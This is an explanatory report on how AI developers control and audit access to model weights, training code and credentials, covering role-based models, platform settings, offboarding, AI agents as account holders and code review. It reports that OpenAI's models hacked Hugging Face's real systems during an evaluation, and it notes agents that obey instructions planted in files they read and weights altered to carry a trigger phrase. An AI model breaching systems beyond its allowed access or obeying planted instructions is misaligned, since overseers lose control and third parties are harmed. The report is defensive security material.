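# Who can reach model weights and training code inside AI companies, and how that access is controlled and audited

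## What needs protecting, and from whom?

Access control means deciding who may read, use or change information in a computer system, and making the system enforce those decisions. Companies and institutes that train AI models ("developers" in this report) apply it to their own engineers, contractors and software as well as to outsiders. A few files inside such a company can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and many people need those files to do their jobs. Customers normally use a finished model through a website or programming interface, without receiving a copy of it. How developers control that use is a separate subject.

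Most of the ideas are older than the AI industry. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described them for shared computers, on which many people kept files. Engineers still use much of its vocabulary.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, devoted a report to protecting weights, mainly because a model costs far more to train than to run. Estimates at the time put training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though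 it may be possible to work that out from the weights. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said that a thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can remove its trained refusals with a little further training.

Someone who can change the weights could replace the real file with an altered one that behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears. The developer might then release the altered model under its own name.

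A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and a long run leaves many of them. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the final model, but it may also predate the safety training. Extra copies are themselves a weakness. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways an attacker can bypass a security system.

Training code is the source code, configuration and scripts a developer uses to train, test and release a model. Reading it shows how the developer builds its models. Someone who can change it can influence every model it later produces, since editing a few lines is enough to drop part of the training data or switch off a test.

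The difference between what someone gains by reading an asset and by changing it is largest for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation with a finished model. Reading one reveals only the product's rules and perhaps some hints for evading them, while changing one alters the model's behavior for every user without retraining or new weights. The same difference applies to other configuration files, such as those that set which checkpoint the product runs. Because these files are short and look unimportant, a developer may guard them less closely than the weights.

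Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. Anyone who can read a credential can usually act as its owner, so permission to read a file containing a key effectively grants all the access the key allows, which can include permission to make changes elsewhere. An intruder who can alter the list of accepted keys can add one and use it to return later.

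Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of these insights with the theft of weights. Someone who steals weights gets a working model. A stolen training method can improve several generations of models, but only if the thief already has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Insights are found in code, documents and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation, which file permissions can't prevent.

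### Theft and tampering

Security specialists call the unauthorized release of information a loss of confidentiality and its unauthorized modification a loss of integrity. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished these two and added a third category, denial of use, in which an intruder stops rightful users from getting at their own files, for example by deleting the only copy of a checkpoint. They also noted that an intruder can modify information without being able to see it. For example, an account with permission to write to a storage folder but not read from it can still overwrite the files there.

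So read access and write access need different controls. Against theft, a developer limits the number of people who can read a file, keeps copies on few machines and watches for large transfers. The weights of the most capable models run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Detecting a theft afterwards helps little, because nobody can recall a copy, but a developer can undo tampering if somebody notices it and a clean earlier version exists. Against tampering, the developer therefore has a second person check each change before it takes effect, records who changed what, and computes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number that comes out differently if anyone alters the file. None of these controls stops anyone from reading the file. Encryption keeps people without the key from reading a file's contents, but it does not stop them from deleting the file.

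Saltzer and Schroeder listed executing a file as a third permission, alongside reading and writing it. The distinction matters a great deal for AI models because an engineer can query a model without being able to copy its weights. RAND judged that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them.

Published advice for AI developers focuses heavily on preventing theft. RAND called integrity and source code important but left both out of its 2024 report, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed integrity only where it affects secrecy. A developer could follow both reports closely and still not have settled who may change its training code.

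### Four kinds of threat

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources, which includes former staff. CISA's definition of the threat also covers unintentional damage by people who mean no harm.

**The dishonest employee** is the obvious case, but recruiters often use subtler methods than bribery. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a skilled recruiter builds a story around what the target already believes, such as that AI should be free for everyone or that a journalist needs to see what a model can do. The recruiter asks for small favors first, and each one becomes material for blackmail. Nevo also described threats against relatives and, more rarely, well-funded organizations that train candidates and send them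 to be hired. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes insiders who leak information or sabotage equipment to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal. They may prefer tampering to theft.

**A careless employee** may delete the wrong checkpoint, upload code to a personal account or talk too freely at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible to exploit for attackers at every skill level, from amateurs to states. Punishment and surveillance are poor responses to honest mistakes. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's repository, recommends better training and procedures to reduce mistakes, and better worker engagement to reduce negligence.

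**The outsider with a stolen account** tricks an employee into giving up a password, guesses it, or finds an exposed key, and then tries to gain more access. The company's systems treat this person as the employee. A practitioner commented in Security Magazine that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard for a company to tell whether the cause is malice, error or a hijacked account. Limiting what an account can reach works in all three cases.

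**The partner or contractor** has legitimate access but works for a different company. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner, Microsoft. With such an arrangement, the developer also has to trust the partner's hiring, user accounts and administrators, who are not on the developer's own staff list.

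Software now has a good deal of access too, through service accounts, which are accounts used by software instead of people. AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) work through these accounts. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reported in September that CISA had added material on AI to its guide for insider threat programs. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, which draws on comments from security vendors, argues that "insider" now includes agents and service accounts, but that most companies' rules don't yet reflect this. The point is sound, even though vendors have products to sell, because an agent can make a careless mistake and an outsider can steal its key.

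### The basic terms

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard. The guard needs to know who is at the door and whether that person may come in.

Authentication verifies a claimed identity, for example with a password. Authorization grants access to a particular thing. An engineer can sign in successfully and still lack authorization to open a colleague's project.

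A role is a named set of permissions that goes with a job, such as "evaluation engineer." Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people, instead of granting permissions person by person. A newcomer gets the right access on the first day, and a manager can see what a whole team may do. But a role tends to collect every permission that any of its holders ever needed. A US government standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Least Privilege*, therefore requires organizations to review each role's privileges at set intervals and remove those that nobody needs.

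That requirement applies the 1975 paper's principle of least privilege, under which each person and program should have only the access that the job at hand requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued first that this limits the damage from accidents and errors, and second that it guards against deliberate misuse. They added that if someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Developers now commonly take the rule to cover time as well, so that access ends when the task does.

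Two further principles in the paper support it. The first is that a system should refuse access unless permission has been granted. Someone refused by mistake complains, and an administrator fixes the error the same day, but mistaken access may continue for years because nobody has reason to complain. The second is that the system should check every access to every object, including during maintenance and recovery.

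Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person can misuse the system alone, though two people working together still could. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example that the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A company can enforce this in advance, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or at the moment of action, by requiring two different authorized people. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a catalog of software supply-chain controls, would stop contracted developers from moving code they wrote into live use. CSF Tools' *Separation of Duties* adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit, since they could otherwise grant themselves access and alter the record to hide it.

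### One engineer's day

Take an engineer who works on how a model writes software. Details vary between companies, but her day might run as follows.

When an employee signs in, the identity provider, the central company service that holds staff accounts and signs people in to other systems, asks for a password and a second proof such as a hardware key. This step, called authentication, only establishes who she is. Other systems then accept the result for some hours so that she doesn't have to keep signing in. During that time, a thief who copies the open session from her laptop may not need the password, and an employee whom the company dismisses at noon may still have a session from nine o'clock. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward systems that remember the result of a check, because the person's authority may have changed since.

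Next she copies a repository, a store of code together with its history of changes. The platform looks up her project membership (her listed role in the project) and finds that she may read the repository. Once the copy is on her laptop, the platform no longer controls it, so she can edit a file without any check. The 1975 paper called control after release "putting strings on information," and found such mechanisms rare and incomplete. The platform next checks her access when she tries to send her change back, which requires write access and perhaps a colleague's approval.

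When an employee starts a training run on the company's shared machines, the scheduling system checks that her role may use them. The run then uses a service account to read the training data and write the checkpoints. This can give her more access than her role officially allows. Her code runs with the service account's permissions, so if that account can open another team's weights, she can reach them even if her role forbids it. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a related problem by asking whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, and who can change the rule about who changes it.

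Suppose an employee wants to see how a new checkpoint performs. If she only needs its scores on some test problems, the storage system can release the weights to the testing machines, and she can receive the results. If she wants to study the weights themselves, she needs read access, and the storage system must grant or refuse access to something she could copy and take away. The system can record either request, and the record is useful if she cannot alter it and somebody reviews it.

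### The price of restriction

Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He told Rodriguez and Harris that in some sense they needed it. People who develop models, run the infrastructure or study a model's inner workings all have legitimate reasons to use the weights. He still thought the number was far too high, and gave the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98 percent sure that each one can be trusted not to steal them. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves a nearly two-in-three chance that at least one does.

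The 98 percent figure is a guess, and the calculation covers no stated period. With 300 people, it would put the chance of no leak at about 0.2 percent, which seems too low for an ordinary year. Nevo called the estimate somewhat simplistic. It is harder to dispute that each additional person with read access adds some risk, even if all of them are trustworthy by normal standards.

Restricting access can also slow research. Some staff RAND interviewed complained about the prospect of working with weights only through code approved in advance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observed that research teams often need broad access to training methods to apply and improve them, and expected strict protection of insights to interfere with daily work more than strict protection of weights does. An engineer who cannot see a neighboring team's code may spend a week rebuilding it, or may miss a bug in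 it that is spoiling her own results. Broad access also has some security value, because the more colleagues read the training code, the more likely one of them is to notice a change that should not be there. A developer that closes its code to prevent theft may therefore make tampering a little easier to hide.

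## How do company accounts and project membership decide who gets in?

When an engineer requests a copy of the training repository, the platform grants or refuses the request within a second, based on records that several people have entered in several systems. For example, a hypothetical developer has 300 staff, including 40 on the training team and 15 others who administer the company's systems. Software uses another 20 accounts.

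A new engineer's access starts in the personnel department, which records her name, start date and team. The identity provider reads that record, creates her account and, because she is on the training team, adds it to a group called "training." On the code platform, an administrator has given that group a role in the project that holds the training repository. The role lets members read files and send changes. The checkpoints are in a storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud provider's machines, and another administrator has given the same group permission to read its contents.

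If every entry is correct, she gets the access she needs without anyone deciding about her individually. But if nobody tells the personnel department that she has changed teams, every later system goes on treating her as a member of the training team. A project administrator can also skip the earlier steps and add her to the project by hand, and that grant then has no connection with her personnel record. Even for accounts that a company controls completely, GitHub's *About Enterprise Managed Users* describes both manual membership and membership that follows the identity provider's groups.

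### The formal model

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the middle of this chain a precise form. Their simplest model has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and a set of sessions S. A permission approves one kind of access to one or more objects, so it can be as narrow as reading a single file or as broad as reading every file in a department. Two relations join the sets:

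- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, lists which users hold which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, lists which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many: a user can hold several roles, and several roles can contain the same permission. A session *s* belongs to one user, who activates some or all of her roles in it. Her permissions in that session are

permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }, taken over every role *r* active in *s*.

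In words, she may do anything that at least one of her active roles allows.

Placing roles between users and permissions means administrators have fewer entries to manage. If each of the 40 training engineers needs the same 25 permissions, granting them person by person takes 1,000 entries. With a role, it takes 25 entries in PA and 40 in UA, or 65 in total. When an engineer leaves the team, an administrator deletes one entry instead of finding and deleting 25. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999) argues that this also helps security, because the more links between users and permissions a company has to manage, the greater the risk that people keep access they should have lost.

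A role differs from an ordinary group of users, though the two look alike to an administrator. Sandhu and colleagues expected a role to make listing its members and listing its permissions about equally easy, with only a few people controlling both. They remarked that many supposedly role-based products fail one or both tests. Their example of an ordinary group was the Unix group, whose members are quick to list, but finding out what the group can open generally means searching the entire file system. The "training" group at the invented developer has the same weakness. The identity provider can list its members, but its permissions are spread over the code platform, the cloud provider and any other system that accepts the group.

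Under the union rule, permissions only add up. The 1996 model has no negative permissions, so an administrator can't cancel a strong role by assigning a weak one. Suppose an engineer has read access to a repository through her team and write access through a project she helped with two years ago. Removing her from the team changes nothing, because the old project role still lets her read and write. Someone who wants to know why she can open a file has to find every role that gives her access, and has to remove her from all of them to block it.

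Role hierarchies give people further routes to access, because a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. A project supervisor, for example, can do whatever the project's programmers and test engineers can do. This matches most organization charts but conflicts with least privilege, since a research director who supervises the training team may never need to download a checkpoint. Sandhu and colleagues proposed putting some of the test engineers' permissions, such as access to unfinished work, in a private role that the supervisor doesn't inherit.

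They also described constraints, which are rules about which assignments the system will accept. A company can declare two roles mutually exclusive, cap the number of people in a role, or require that someone already belong to a project before taking on a task in it. Mutual exclusion enforces separation of duties only if account identifiers and people match one to one, because an engineer with two accounts can hold one of the exclusive roles on each.

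Changing the assignments also requires a permission, which the paper gives to separate administrative roles. If the company bars anyone from holding both an administrative and an ordinary role, administrators can decide who reads the weights without being able to read them, though they could still give an accomplice access. The paper also states that a security officer can configure the access model in a way that violates least privilege.

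### Roles on three platforms

GitHub and GitLab host code. Hugging Face also hosts models and datasets, so someone with read access to a repository there may be able to download the weights. All three use roles, but people get them in different ways on each platform. The comparison below draws on GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, GitLab's *Members of a project* and Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*. A resource group is a set of repositories with its own list of members.

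| | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest role that lets someone copy the files | Read | Reporter | read |
| Who can add people | The repository's Admins | The project's Maintainers and Owners | The resource group's admins |
| What can give every member access | A base permission for the whole organization | Membership of a parent group | An organization-wide role, or auto-join |
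| How access spreads | From a parent team to its child teams | From a parent group to the projects inside it, and through invited groups | An organization-wide role covers private repositories that belong to no resource group |
| How to admit someone to chosen projects only | Add an outside collaborator | Add the person directly to the project | Give the no_access role, then add the person to chosen resource groups |

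GitHub has five repository roles: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Even Read lets its holder copy the whole repository. Write also lets its holder send changes, merge them and run automated workflows. An Admin can also decide who else gets in, make a private repository public, and merge a change into a protected branch (a version of the code that people can change only under set conditions) without an approving review. The organization's owners have Admin access to every repository it owns. Under the 1996 model, Write on one repository and Write on another are separate roles because they contain different permissions. A company with 200 repositories therefore has 1,000 roles to track before it creates any of its own.

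GitHub teams can contain other teams, and a child team inherits its parent's access, according to GitHub's *About teams*. Any access an administrator grants to "research" also goes to "research/training" and the other teams under "research". Someone who checks only the training team's own grants would miss this inherited access.

GitLab has more ways to inherit access. A person can be a direct member of a project, a member of a parent group that contains it, a member of another group invited to the project, or a member of a group invited to the parent. GitLab shows the source of each membership on the project's member page, which helps with the tracing that the union rule makes necessary. Someone with two sources is listed and counted twice, so the total on that page can exceed the number of people.

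Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes a read role that covers the organization's repositories and a write role that lets its holder create repositories and delete or rename any of them. A private repository is hidden from other members only if it is in a resource group. If an engineer uploads a new checkpoint to a private repository and forgets to add the repository to a group, every member with the read role can download the checkpoint. Auto-join can also undo the restriction by adding all members of the organization to a resource group at a chosen role, including people who joined before an administrator switched it on. Depending on its setting, it also adds members with the no_access role.

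### Everyone by default, or members only

How much all this matters depends on the base permission, GitHub's term for the access a member has without being added to anything. GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization* says that it applies to every member across all the organization's repositories, and that a higher grant on a particular repository overrides it. Under the union rule, a lower grant has no effect. Outside collaborators don't receive the base permission. Microsoft's *Managing enterprise access, permissions, and governance* describes them as people, such as consultants and temporary staff, who can work on one or more repositories without belonging to the organization. An accountant on the permanent staff may therefore be able to read every repository, while a contractor who works on the training code can read only one.

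At the invented developer, a base permission of read lets all 300 staff read the training repository, or 320 accounts if the service accounts are also members. Setting the base permission to none limits access to the 40 engineers, 15 administrators and 20 service accounts with a role in the project, 75 in total. That removes access from 245 of the 320 accounts, about 77 percent. An outsider could have obtained the code by stealing any one of those 245.

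Service accounts now make up more than a quarter of the remaining accounts, so they are the obvious ones to check next. If only five of them run training jobs, removing the others reduces the total to 60. But if somebody invites a group containing the whole staff to the project, perhaps to save time before a demonstration, all 300 people can read the repository again.

Published advice disagrees about whether all members of an organization should have access to its repositories by default. The Open Source Security Foundation's *default_repository_permission_is_not_none* rates such access as a high-severity fault and recommends granting access on demand, partly because members can see a new repository even if someone meant to restrict it. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, proposes something similar in *Set new default settings for orgs*. Microsoft's training text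 suggests considering read access for all members, to improve management and security. That can make sense for ordinary product code, where more readers may find more bugs. It's hard to justify for a training repository, because most staff would never open the files but their access would still add to the risk of a leak.

On GitHub, a company can let every member read its ordinary code while restricting access to its training code. Every member can read a repository marked "internal," even when the base permission is none. So the company can set the base permission to none, mark its ordinary code internal and keep the training repository private. An administrator who marks the training repository internal by mistake lets every member read it.

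Companies can't safely assume they know their current setting, because descriptions of the default differ. A 2021 archived copy of GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization* states that members have read access by default to the organization's repositories, while the current version limits that statement to public repositories. The Eclipse proposal quotes technical documentation in which the default is simply "read." Changing the setting affects both existing and new members, but it doesn't automatically update permissions on private forks, which are separate copies of a repository made on GitHub.

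### Joining, moving and leaving

Single sign-on lets other systems accept the identity provider's check of who a user is, but it doesn't by itself create or remove accounts in those systems. That requires automatic provisioning, usually through SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that lets the identity provider add, update and remove accounts elsewhere.

How a new employee gets in depends mainly on whether they use a personal account or one the company controls. Many GitHub organizations admit personal accounts, which may be older than the job. GitHub also offers managed accounts, which the identity provider creates and the company controls, including the username. Hugging Face's *User Provisioning (SCIM)* describes a similar choice. With basic provisioning, the newcomer must already have an account and accept an invitation. With managed provisioning, the identity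 provider creates the account and the person becomes a member immediately. Organizations can also require a second proof of identity and, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, have an administrator approve new users whose email addresses match the company's domain.

An engineer's access gets less attention when she moves between teams than when she joins or leaves the company, because nothing forces anyone to act. Her new manager asks for the access she now needs, but her old manager has no reason to ask for the old access to be removed, and may even want her to keep it for a few weeks in case of questions. Under the union rule she then has both teams' permissions, and after three moves she may have more access than anyone who stayed on one team. Groups in the identity provider help, because when an administrator moves her from one group to another, Hugging Face removes her from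 the resource groups linked to the old one and adds her to those linked to the new one. This changes only the access she got through a group, so she keeps any role a colleague gave her directly.

Inherited access can make it difficult to remove an employee's old permissions when she moves to another project. On GitLab, an administrator can remove an inherited member only from the parent group, which also ends her inherited access to every other project in it. If she still needs two of those projects, someone has to add her back to each one, which is more work than leaving her access unchanged.

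Removing a departing employee from the identity provider often doesn't end all their access, though it should. GitHub's *About SCIM for organizations* describes what happens when a company uses single sign-on without provisioning. The employee's session eventually expires, but they remain a member of the organization, and access tokens they authorized earlier keep working. To end their access completely, an owner has to remove them in the identity provider and then on GitHub.

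Provisioning removes the second step but has its own weak points. If somebody invited the employee to GitHub by hand, the platform may not have linked the account to its SCIM identity, and later removal through the identity provider can fail. The connection also runs under one GitHub user's authorization. If that user leaves the company, provisioning stops for everybody, including the removal of access. GitHub recommends creating a dedicated account for the connection. That account has to be an owner of the organization, which gives it Admin rights to every repository, so the developer needs to guard it well.

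Administrators who don't learn how to cut off an account until an intruder is using it will lose time. GitHub says that on its self-hosted version, administrators can't directly suspend a provisioned user once SCIM is on. They must do it in the identity provider or, if that has a fault, through an API. GitLab warns that a removed Maintainer or Owner may be able to get back in, and lists remedies such as blocking the account or ending its session.

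Deleting a departing employee's account can also destroy work that the company still needs. Under managed sign-on at Hugging Face, an administrator can deactivate the account, which preserves its content and can be reversed, or delete it, which permanently destroys the account "along with all content they created." That content could include model checkpoints the employee uploaded.

### What the controls don't reach

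Even when a company handles a departure well, the person leaving can keep some access, most obviously through a copy of the code on a laptop. GitLab and GitHub are both built on Git, which normally gives everyone who works on the code a complete copy of the repository, including its history. GitLab acknowledges that access controls can't stop an authorized user from uploading that copy to a private project or another server, and says the same is true of all such platforms. GitHub's *Removing a member from your organization* leaves it to the company to make sure that former members delete confidential material. The company can wipe its own laptops and ask the person leaving to sign a statement, but neither step recovers files that were already copied elsewhere.

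If a member has forked a private GitLab project, the fork may keep receiving changes from the original after the member is removed. Webhooks, which send notices of activity to an outside address, also keep working. GitLab therefore advises administrators to check for both before removing someone.

Long-lived keys pose a similar problem. A deploy key lets a program read or write to a repository without signing in as a person. GitHub warns that anyone who holds the private half of the key can use it even after leaving the organization, because the key belongs to the repository rather than to a member. An engineer who set up an automated build two years ago may still have the key on a computer at home. Removing her account doesn't disable it, so administrators must also replace the key.

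The 20 service accounts have no personnel records, so they never go through the events that prompt a company to review a person's access, such as a resignation or a change of team. A developer has to name a person responsible for each account, set an end date, and change the account's credentials when that person leaves.

Default settings also affect access. GitHub runs automated jobs through a service called Actions and gives each job a token that lets it act on the repository. Until February 2023, that token could both read and write by default. GitHub (2023) judged this too permissive and made read-only the default for new organizations and enterprises, but existing ones kept the old setting. A company that set up its organization in 2021 and never changed the setting may still give write access to every automated job, including jobs that only run tests.

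Personal accounts are harder to deal with, because staff have good reasons for them. Managed accounts on Hugging Face can't publish anything or join other organizations. Hugging Face notes that researchers who want to release a dataset or contribute to somebody else's model need a separate personal account, which their employer doesn't control. Both accounts may well be open on the same laptop. The managed account prevents accidental publication and lets the employer end access cleanly, but it does little to stop an engineer who has decided to take a file and can copy it from one account to the other.

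### Access that switches itself off

Many permissions go unused for most of the week. GitLab can sort a project's members by the date of their last activity, which helps identify people who are no longer active. But this won't reveal an engineer who signs in every morning and uses only four of her 25 permissions. To find unused permissions on active accounts, the developer needs to compare the permissions each account holds with those it has used over some period, such as 90 days.

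Powerful permissions that are rarely used are good candidates for just-in-time access, where a user requests them for a limited period and the system removes them when it ends. The 1996 model already allowed users to keep a powerful role switched off until they needed it, but its simplest version left this entirely to their discretion, which just-in-time access removes.

The hypothetical developer has 15 administrators. If they hold their rights permanently, their accounts are privileged for a total of 15 × 168 = 2,520 hours a week. If each of them activates the rights for two hours a week, the total falls to 15 × 2 = 30 hours, a reduction of almost 99 percent. An intruder who takes over one administrator's account at a random moment would then have a 2 in 168 chance, or about 1.2 percent, of finding the rights switched on.

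But an intruder who controls the account doesn't have to act at a random moment. They can wait for the administrator to activate the rights, or request them in the administrator's name. The protection therefore depends heavily on what activation requires. Requiring a fresh touch of a hardware key stops a thief who has only copied a session, and requiring a second administrator's approval also stops most dishonest insiders. If anyone signed in can activate the rights by pressing a button, the fall from 2,520 to 30 mainly reflects how honest staff behave.

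An administrator could also do lasting harm within two hours, for example by creating a deploy key that keeps working after the administrator's rights expire. The system should therefore record new keys and new grants separately, and someone other than the administrator should review them. On GitLab, an administrator can set an expiration date for a project member's access, but Maintainers keep their full permissions until that date, including the ability to extend their own expiration date.

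The method is less useful for the training team's ordinary work. Engineers who edit the training code all day would renew their access every morning and soon stop reading the prompt. It works better for administrators and for occasional tasks such as retrieving an old checkpoint. It also needs an emergency way in, because a failure in the approval system could otherwise lock out the people who have to repair it.

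### AI agents as account holders

Sandhu and colleagues treated a user as a human being, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots." AI agents that edit code or start training runs need permissions, so developers now have to decide how to extend the concept to them.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's rights. It runs on the engineer's laptop or in her cloud workspace with the sessions and tokens already there, so nobody has to set anything up, and she remains answerable for the result. But the agent then has access to everything her job might involve, plus whatever access she has kept from earlier jobs. This conflicts with least privilege, the principle that access should be limited to what the task requires. For example, if she can write to 12 repositories and read two buckets of checkpoints, an agent she asks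 to repair a failing test in one repository has access to all 14 places but needs only one.

An agent can do more harm than the engineer with the same excess access, which the company tolerates in her case. She works slowly, on one thing at a time, and would probably notice if a web page told her to upload the checkpoints. An agent can misread an instruction, or follow one that somebody has planted in a file it was reading, and take many actions before she notices. If she runs ten agents, ten programs hold her full set of permissions. The access records will show her name against everything they do, so an investigator may be unable to tell her actions from theirs. The only quick way to stop the agents may be to suspend her account.

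The alternative is to give the agent its own service account, with a role that fits the task. Administrators can then see what it did and switch it off without locking anybody out. But this can also give too many people access. If the developer builds one research assistant for the whole company and gives its account read access to the training repository, all 300 staff can ask it what is in the code. The repository is then effectively open to everyone again, even though the membership list has grown only from 75 accounts to 76.

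A safer rule is to allow an action only if both the agent's role and the permissions of the person giving the instruction allow it. That replaces a union with an intersection:

permissions(agent acting for user) = permissions(agent) ∩ permissions(user).

The company-wide assistant refuses to answer the accountant's question about the training code because he can't open the repository himself. The training engineer's agent can't reach the checkpoints because its own role doesn't include them. The 1996 model ties each session to a single user, so a developer has to add the rule that checks both the user's and the agent's permissions. The agent's service also needs a reliable way to identify who is asking, which becomes difficult when one agent gives instructions to another.

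Security writers have begun to make similar recommendations in general terms. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* argues that companies may need to treat agents as privileged identities, and raises the questions of which credentials an agent holds and how fast somebody can revoke them. This is trade-press advice unsupported by measurements, but an administrator would ask the same questions about a new colleague with broad access.

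The most detailed account of a developer restricting its own models' access comes from OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the company's models had hacked Hugging Face's real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its internal safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both as reasons for tightening security in its research environments, and argued that the risks of developing and testing a model internally grow with its capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging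 Face specifically."

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a narrower way of executing code fairly quickly and then went through the remaining workloads one by one, deciding which could resume. Some needed changes first. The new requirements include:

- stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model or from another untrusted source;
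- network limits designed so that an intruder who takes over one workload, or one supporting service, can't reach the internet or other internal networks by that alone;
- fewer standing privileges, and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable.

OpenAI applied the strictest version to work involving Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to other cyber-related workloads. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments. Safety and alignment workloads were due to move first.

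Reducing standing privileges is the same remedy as the administrators' two hours a week. A role limits what an account may do, but that limit fails if a program obtains a stronger account's credentials. Network isolation still restricts which machines the program can contact, whichever account it uses. A developer that lets agents run code they have written has good reason to want both, since it can't foresee everything the code will do.

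OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run that used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for signs such as unauthorized access or data theft. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

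All of this is OpenAI's own description. The company did not say how many privileges it removed or whether its agents have their own accounts or use staff accounts, so an outsider can't tell how close the new environments come to least privilege. The post gives more detail about how the security work disrupted research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the work.

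## How does code review limit what one engineer can change?

An engineer with write access to a repository can normally change its code on her own. Under code review, someone other than the author reads each change before it takes effect. Companies use review to catch mistakes and spread knowledge of the code, and an informal custom is enough for those purposes. Review also becomes an access control if the platform blocks every change that a colleague hasn't approved. This is a form of two-party authorization, in which an action requires a second authorized person's approval.

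Nevo guessed, when discussing theft, that a company can be 98 percent sure of each employee's honesty. The same figure gives a rough estimate of how much review limits tampering. Among the invented developer's 40 training engineers, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. The chance that at least two are dishonest is about 19 percent, and those two would still have to find each other without alerting anyone else. A lone engineer can also try to slip a harmful change past an honest colleague, so the protection depends heavily on how carefully reviewers read.

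Code review does not stop people from reading code. An engineer can steal the training code without proposing a change to it, and reviewers need to see the code they are approving. Reading the most sensitive files, above all the weights, should therefore require separate approval.

### From a proposal to a running system

Suppose an engineer wants to change the script that filters the training data. The main version of the shared code is a protected branch, so the platform blocks direct changes to it. She instead edits her own copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her changes into the main version.

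The platform then checks for approvals. An administrator sets how many the branch needs and which roles can give them. Some files also have code owners, the people or teams whom the repository lists as responsible for them. If the data team owns the filtering script, approval from a colleague on another team isn't enough. The list of owners is often a file in the same repository. If nobody owns that file, the engineer could propose a small edit that makes her an owner of the script and get any colleague to approve it.

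If an engineer adds code to a change after a colleague has approved it, she can merge the new code without anyone else reading it, unless the platform cancels the earlier approval.

Automated checks, such as tests of whether the code still works, usually run alongside the review. They catch only problems that somebody thought to test for. If the tests are in the same repository as the code, an engineer may be able to weaken one in the same pull request, so the tests also need owners who must approve changes to them.

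After the merge, a build system turns the source code into a program, and a deployment system starts that program on the company's machines. The approval covers only the source code on the code platform, so an engineer who can build a program on her laptop and start it on those machines can skip every earlier step. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* notes that this also happens by accident, when a developer deploys a test version by mistake or somebody in a hurry bypasses the tests.

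Administrators are the other weak point, because a GitHub Admin can merge into a protected branch without an approving review. If the invented developer's 15 administrators all have that right, a harmful change takes either two dishonest engineers or one dishonest administrator. On Nevo's figure, the chance that the company employs people who could make such a change rises from 19 to about 40 percent. The company can apply the review rule to administrators too, but anyone who can edit the rule can switch it off, merge a change and switch it back on. The company therefore needs a record of every change to the rule, kept where those administrators can't alter it.

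### What SLSA requires

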